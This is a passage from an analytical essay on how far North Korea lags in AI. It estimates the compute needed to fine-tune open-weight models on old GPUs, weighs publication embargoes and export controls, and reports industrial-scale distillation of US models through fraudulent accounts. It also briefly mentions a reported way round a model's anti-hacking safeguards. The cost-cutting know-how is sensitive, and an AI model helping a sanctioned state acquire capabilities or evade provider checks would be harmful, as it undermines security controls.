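6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

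which takes one P100 about a week.

The card's 16 gigabytes of memory are just enough, because 7 billion weights at two bytes each fill 14 of them. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published QLoRA, a method that stores the frozen weights at half a byte each. The model then takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits even on the RTX 2070, though it runs somewhat more slowly. Fine-tuning all the weights in the standard way would need 112 gigabytes, or at least seven P100s.

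The table compares several jobs at the same 30% utilisation. It assumes that 100 cards work 100 times as fast as one and ignores limits on memory.

| Job | FLOP | One P100 | 100 P100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model on 100 million pieces of text | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 week | 2 hours |
| The same on 2 billion pieces, as for Iran's PersianMind | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 months | 1.5 days |
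| Training Microsoft's Phi-2 (2023) | 2 × 10²² | 110 years | 1.1 years |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 1,600 years | 16 years |
| Training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 million years | 25,000 years |

The figure for Grok 4, an estimate by Epoch AI, is the largest published for any training run. Companies rarely disclose these numbers, so newer models may well have used more. To finish a run of that size in a year, North Korea would need about 2.5 million P100s. At 300 watts each, the cards alone would draw some 750 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the country's average electricity output by South Korean estimates. The power shortages that Yoon lists among the constraints on North Korean AI would therefore rule out a cluster that large, but they are only a nuisance for a cluster of a hundred cards, which draws 30 kilowatts.

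Phi-2 shows how much computation published methods can save. Microsoft trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using about a fourteenth of GPT-3's computation. It scored 57% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with GPT-3's 44%. A group with 100 P100s could train a similar model in just over a year. Another language model wrote part of Phi-2's training text, and the group would also need text of similar quality.

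North Korea can probably afford more computing power. The difficulty is getting the chips delivered, or renting them without the cloud company discovering who the customer is. The United States has moved to seize $1.2 billion that it links to a North Korean hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to a headline alongside Kim Sang-bae's column. A thousand rented H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2022, could train GPT-3 in about nine days at 40% utilisation, which would cost around half a million dollars at two or three dollars per chip per hour.

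### Which lag each shortage lengthens

A shortage of computing power lengthens the capability lag mainly for models that North Korea trains itself. In a year, 100 P100s can do 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google used more than that to train T5, a language model it described in October 2019, so a group with this hardware is about seven years behind in the size of its training runs. Better methods make up for part of that gap. The first leading model to beat Phi-2's MMLU score was DeepMind's Gopher, published in December 2021. If North Korea had shown a self-trained equivalent of Phi-2 in October 2026, its capability lag on that test would have been 58 months. Adapting a recent open-weight model would more likely leave it one to three years behind. The lag of a self-trained model will grow if the frontier's training runs keep getting bigger and North Korea's do not.

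Old hardware has less effect on the research lag, except for methods that only work at large scale. Most of the methods in the January 2025 journals run on a single graphics card but were still six to ten years old, so a lack of computing power can't explain much of the delay. Slow-changing priorities and a shortage of people who know the newer methods seem more likely reasons.

A shortage of skill lengthens the research lag most. A group without an experienced colleague takes longer to reproduce a method and may give up on one that works. The capability lag grows too if poor fine-tuning damages a good foreign model. Co-authors in China and students in Russia are therefore valuable to North Korean research even if there are few of them, because one person who has trained large models can teach a whole institute.

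A shortage of people or computing power doesn't have to delay a first product by much when open weights are available, because a few people with one old graphics card can adapt a small model in weeks. Most of the Fountain of Wisdom's 47 months therefore probably went on deciding to build a chatbot, controlling what it could say and choosing when to show it.

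## Whether delaying or withholding publication lengthens the lag

A laboratory can hold back a paper, leave out the details that make it useful, or keep a model's weights private. Holding something back to keep an isolated country further behind makes sense only if four premises are true:

1. Publication shortens the follower's lag.
2. The follower lacks knowledge more than it lacks computing power.
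3. Nobody else will publish the same thing soon.
4. The added delay is worth more than what science and defence lose.

### What the follower is short of

Most of the deep-learning methods in the January 2025 issues of North Korea's own journals had been free online for six to ten years, so publishing them six months later would have made little noticeable difference to the lag. But the state doesn't treat all subjects alike. Its language-model research may be only two to three years behind, and a group that adapts released weights can have a working program within months, so a six-month delay would lengthen the lag considerably in that field.

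Withholding the recipe for a large training run does not lengthen North Korea's lag, because the country has no known means of carrying one out. But some publications, such as the QLoRA paper on fine-tuning, reduce the need for computing power, and released weights reduce it even more. A laboratory worried about North Korea in particular would therefore gain most by withholding small, capable models and methods for training them with little computing power. Rules that apply only above a high computing threshold cover large models and exempt these small ones.

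*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps followers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Each part of a release has its own zone, and a new insight mainly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves. North Korea seems to be inside the zone for small models' weights and for methods that run on one graphics card, but well below it for frontier-scale training.

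### What an embargo adds

Suppose a laboratory delays a paper by *E* months, and another group publishes the same method *R* months after the laboratory could have. The follower waits for whichever comes first. It may also have some slack, *S*, which is the number of months it could lose without finishing any later. The delay is then

added delay = min(*E*, *R*) − *S*, or zero if that is negative.

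Suppose a laboratory withholds a paper for six months, but a rival publishes the same result after two. A follower that would have used the result immediately is delayed by two months. The remaining four months of the embargo don't delay the follower further, and the laboratory loses priority to its rival.

| Another group publishes after | Follower's slack | Delay added by a six-month embargo |
| --- | --- | --- |
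| More than 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 2 months | None | 2 months |
| More than 6 months | 2 months, because news travels slowly | 4 months |
| 2 months | 2 months, because news travels slowly | None |
| More than 6 months | 7 months, because its GPUs have not arrived | None |

The last row describes a group that needs five months to understand the paper and must wait a year for its chips. A group that already has chips, but slow ones, has no such wait, so every month's delay in getting the paper delays the start of training by a month. The six-month embargo therefore delays training by the full six months, though this matters little if training takes several years.

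A laboratory rarely knows when a rival will publish. If a rival is equally likely to do so in any month, and the average wait is *m* months, a follower with no slack can expect to lose

*m*(1 − e^(−*E*/*m*)) months.

If another group would publish the same result after four months on average, a six-month embargo adds 3.1 months to the lag and a one-year embargo adds 3.8. In a crowded field, most of the benefit therefore comes early, and extending the embargo brings mainly drawbacks.

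An embargo can also make the lag look shorter than it is. Suppose a laboratory finishes a method in January 2027, a rival publishes the same method in March, and the laboratory publishes its own paper in July. A follower that needs 24 months from the first available paper finishes in March 2029. Its true lag, counted from January 2027, is 26 months, two more than if there had been no embargo. An analyst who counts from the laboratory's paper will report only 20.

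Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will publish anyway. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can use the same excuse. Physicists did something similar when Leo Szilard held back a paper in February 1940 and others also withheld results that would have helped a bomb project, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). But the missing papers alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that work on fission had vanished from American journals and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

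The physicists were few and mostly knew each other, whereas AI researchers number in the hundreds of thousands, and many of the best work in China. Asking what would happen if the whole field withheld papers is a sensible way to design a norm. But until others follow the norm, a single laboratory that withholds a paper lengthens the lag only by the delay in the formula.

### What laboratories have held back

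OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first prominent test of whether withholding a model lengthens the lag. OpenAI published the paper on the first day but withheld the full model's weights for nearly nine months. Two graduates published a comparable model after six months, so the policy added at most six months to the lag for groups that needed the weights, and nothing for groups that could train their own model from the paper.

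OpenAI left the technical details, including the training computation, out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It promised no date for releasing them, so followers had to wait for another group to publish similar details. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B with a long paper on how it had trained the model. If that paper was an adequate substitute, OpenAI's decision delayed followers by at most 16 months. The delay was probably shorter, because other groups had already published parts of the method.

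In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI to stop competitors from benefiting (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

The embargo may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that in early 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and that by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's founder says the losses coincided with the tighter rules. But the embargo can explain only part of the fall, because the comparison starts two years before the reported embargo, and staff also blamed rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies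 about to go public.

Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, presumably taking with them knowledge of methods still under embargo. North Korean universities get no such hires. An embargo meant to slow competitors may therefore slow an isolated country more, at least until one of the competitors publishes the methods.

### What governments control

American policy has long protected publication. A 1985 presidential directive stated that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. US export regulations accordingly do not cover published information or research whose results the researchers are free to share and intend to publish. A university can post a training method online without a licence, but a company that keeps a comparable method secret may need a licence to send it to certain countries.

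In January 2025, the US government issued its first rule on exporting model weights. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted published weights. The government rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence of its effect on countries behind the frontier.

On 12 June 2026 the US government instead restricted access to hosted models, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone.

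The government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government had seen. If that is right, *R* was zero and the order added no delay. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government had given it no written details to rebut. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

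Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the federal government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. Lengthening North Korea's lag would require the opposite priority, because a company can close a North Korean account but, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, loses control of weights once it has published them. A review would therefore have to take place before release to have any effect. A compulsory review could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech safeguards.

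China's policy matters more to North Korea, because many of the best open weights are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and unpublished core technology of leading models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten by some public measure. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, and only four have reached two trillion weights.

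The size test would not affect any model that North Korea's known cards can run. Even at half a byte per weight, two trillion weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, and the gaming card named in North Korean papers holds eight. The ranking test is broader, since a small model could reach the top ten for training efficiency. The rules would exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release new weights before the rules take effect. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that access through websites and apps would also need no licence. The ministries asked for comments by 15 November, so the final text may differ.

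### Distillation as a way round secrecy

A company that hides its method but sells access to the model still gives users samples of its output. Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models by disguised means.

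In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. They also wrote that distillation made development times "significantly shorter", but the summary gives no number of months, so the claim can't go into an estimate of the lag.

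Some of the agencies' dates are also inconsistent. They say one DeepSeek campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025 and link it to the training of R1 and V3, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, so those two models could have contributed only to later versions.

China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. There is some support for the idea that distillation happens in both directions. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions that the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models. A centre at Fudan University in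 Shanghai sees the American measures as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

If the agencies are right about Moonshot, distillation can be very fast. They say the company used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and it was unavailable from 12 to 30 June, so Moonshot had at most about four weeks of access, enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one.

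Distillation shortens the capability lag much more than the research lag. A model's answers show what it can do, and sometimes part of its reasoning, but not how its developers trained it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who issued a memo on distillation in April, acknowledged that distilled copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

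Blocking it is difficult. Companies can look for suspicious accounts, and the three agencies advise them to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect an attempt. But Tom's Hardware reports that followers also buy logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts, which account checks can't stop.

North Korea doesn't need to distil American models on a large scale itself, because when a Chinese company distils one and publishes the weights, anyone in Pyongyang with internet access can download them. American secrecy then lengthens North Korea's capability lag only by the time the Chinese company takes to distil and publish the model, plus the wait for a version small enough to run in North Korea.

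### What science and defence lose

People disagree more about the fourth premise than about the other three. Opponents of OpenAI's GPT-2 policy argued that defenders need dangerous tools too. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, published his team's language model at once so that researchers could study and guard against misuse. A University of Washington team published code for Grover, a generator of fake news, partly because a model that writes such text can also help detect it. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2, pointed out that the delay before disclosing software flaws was often only about a month.

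Shevlane and Dafoe answer that software is unusually easy to repair, because a company can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. No such patch can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which criminals had already exploited by imitating a chief executive. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases. But they count only effects on security, and say that the other benefits of open science could still outweigh the harm.

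Giving defenders a head start might avoid the choice between publishing and withholding. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American firms early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares these firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. Within six months, the firms with access had more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. This is evidence of a benefit, but attackers can also learn from each disclosed flaw, and the study does not establish how long the advantage lasts once similar models spread.

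*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) supports the same policy with a mathematical model. Defenders must build and test a patch, while attackers need only a working exploit, so equal access speeds up attackers more. Early release to defenders was the laboratory's best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases. The inputs came from language models standing in for a panel of experts, so that range depends as much on the models' guesses as on observed data.

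Defenders of openness put more weight on what everyone else loses when research is withheld. The head of the startup Iris.ai warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that such rules would stifle innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* presents well-designed openness as a way to train more people and spread useful technology faster. The same effects shorten an isolated country's lag, so a government can't easily get the benefits of openness without also helping isolated countries catch up.

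The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* makes the most concrete proposal on this side. Under it, American laboratories would get the permission they want under competition law to cooperate against threats such as distillation. In exchange, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute mainly worries that developers worldwide now build on Chinese models, which are subject to Beijing's laws.

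Most of those who favour restriction want graded access rather than secrecy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for deciding when to release weights and proposes tiers based on demonstrated safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would let a laboratory share weights only with vetted researchers, or publicly register a restriction and release the material once the risk has fallen. It compares this to the practice of drug companies, which publish trial results but not how to make the drug. Outsiders could then check a laboratory's safety claims, while a follower would learn little about how to build the model.

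The choice between the two sides' proposals may matter little for North Korea's capability lag. A scheduled American release would shorten the lag only if the model were better than Chinese open-weight models of the same size, and vetted access would lengthen it only if Chinese companies also vetted access to their models.
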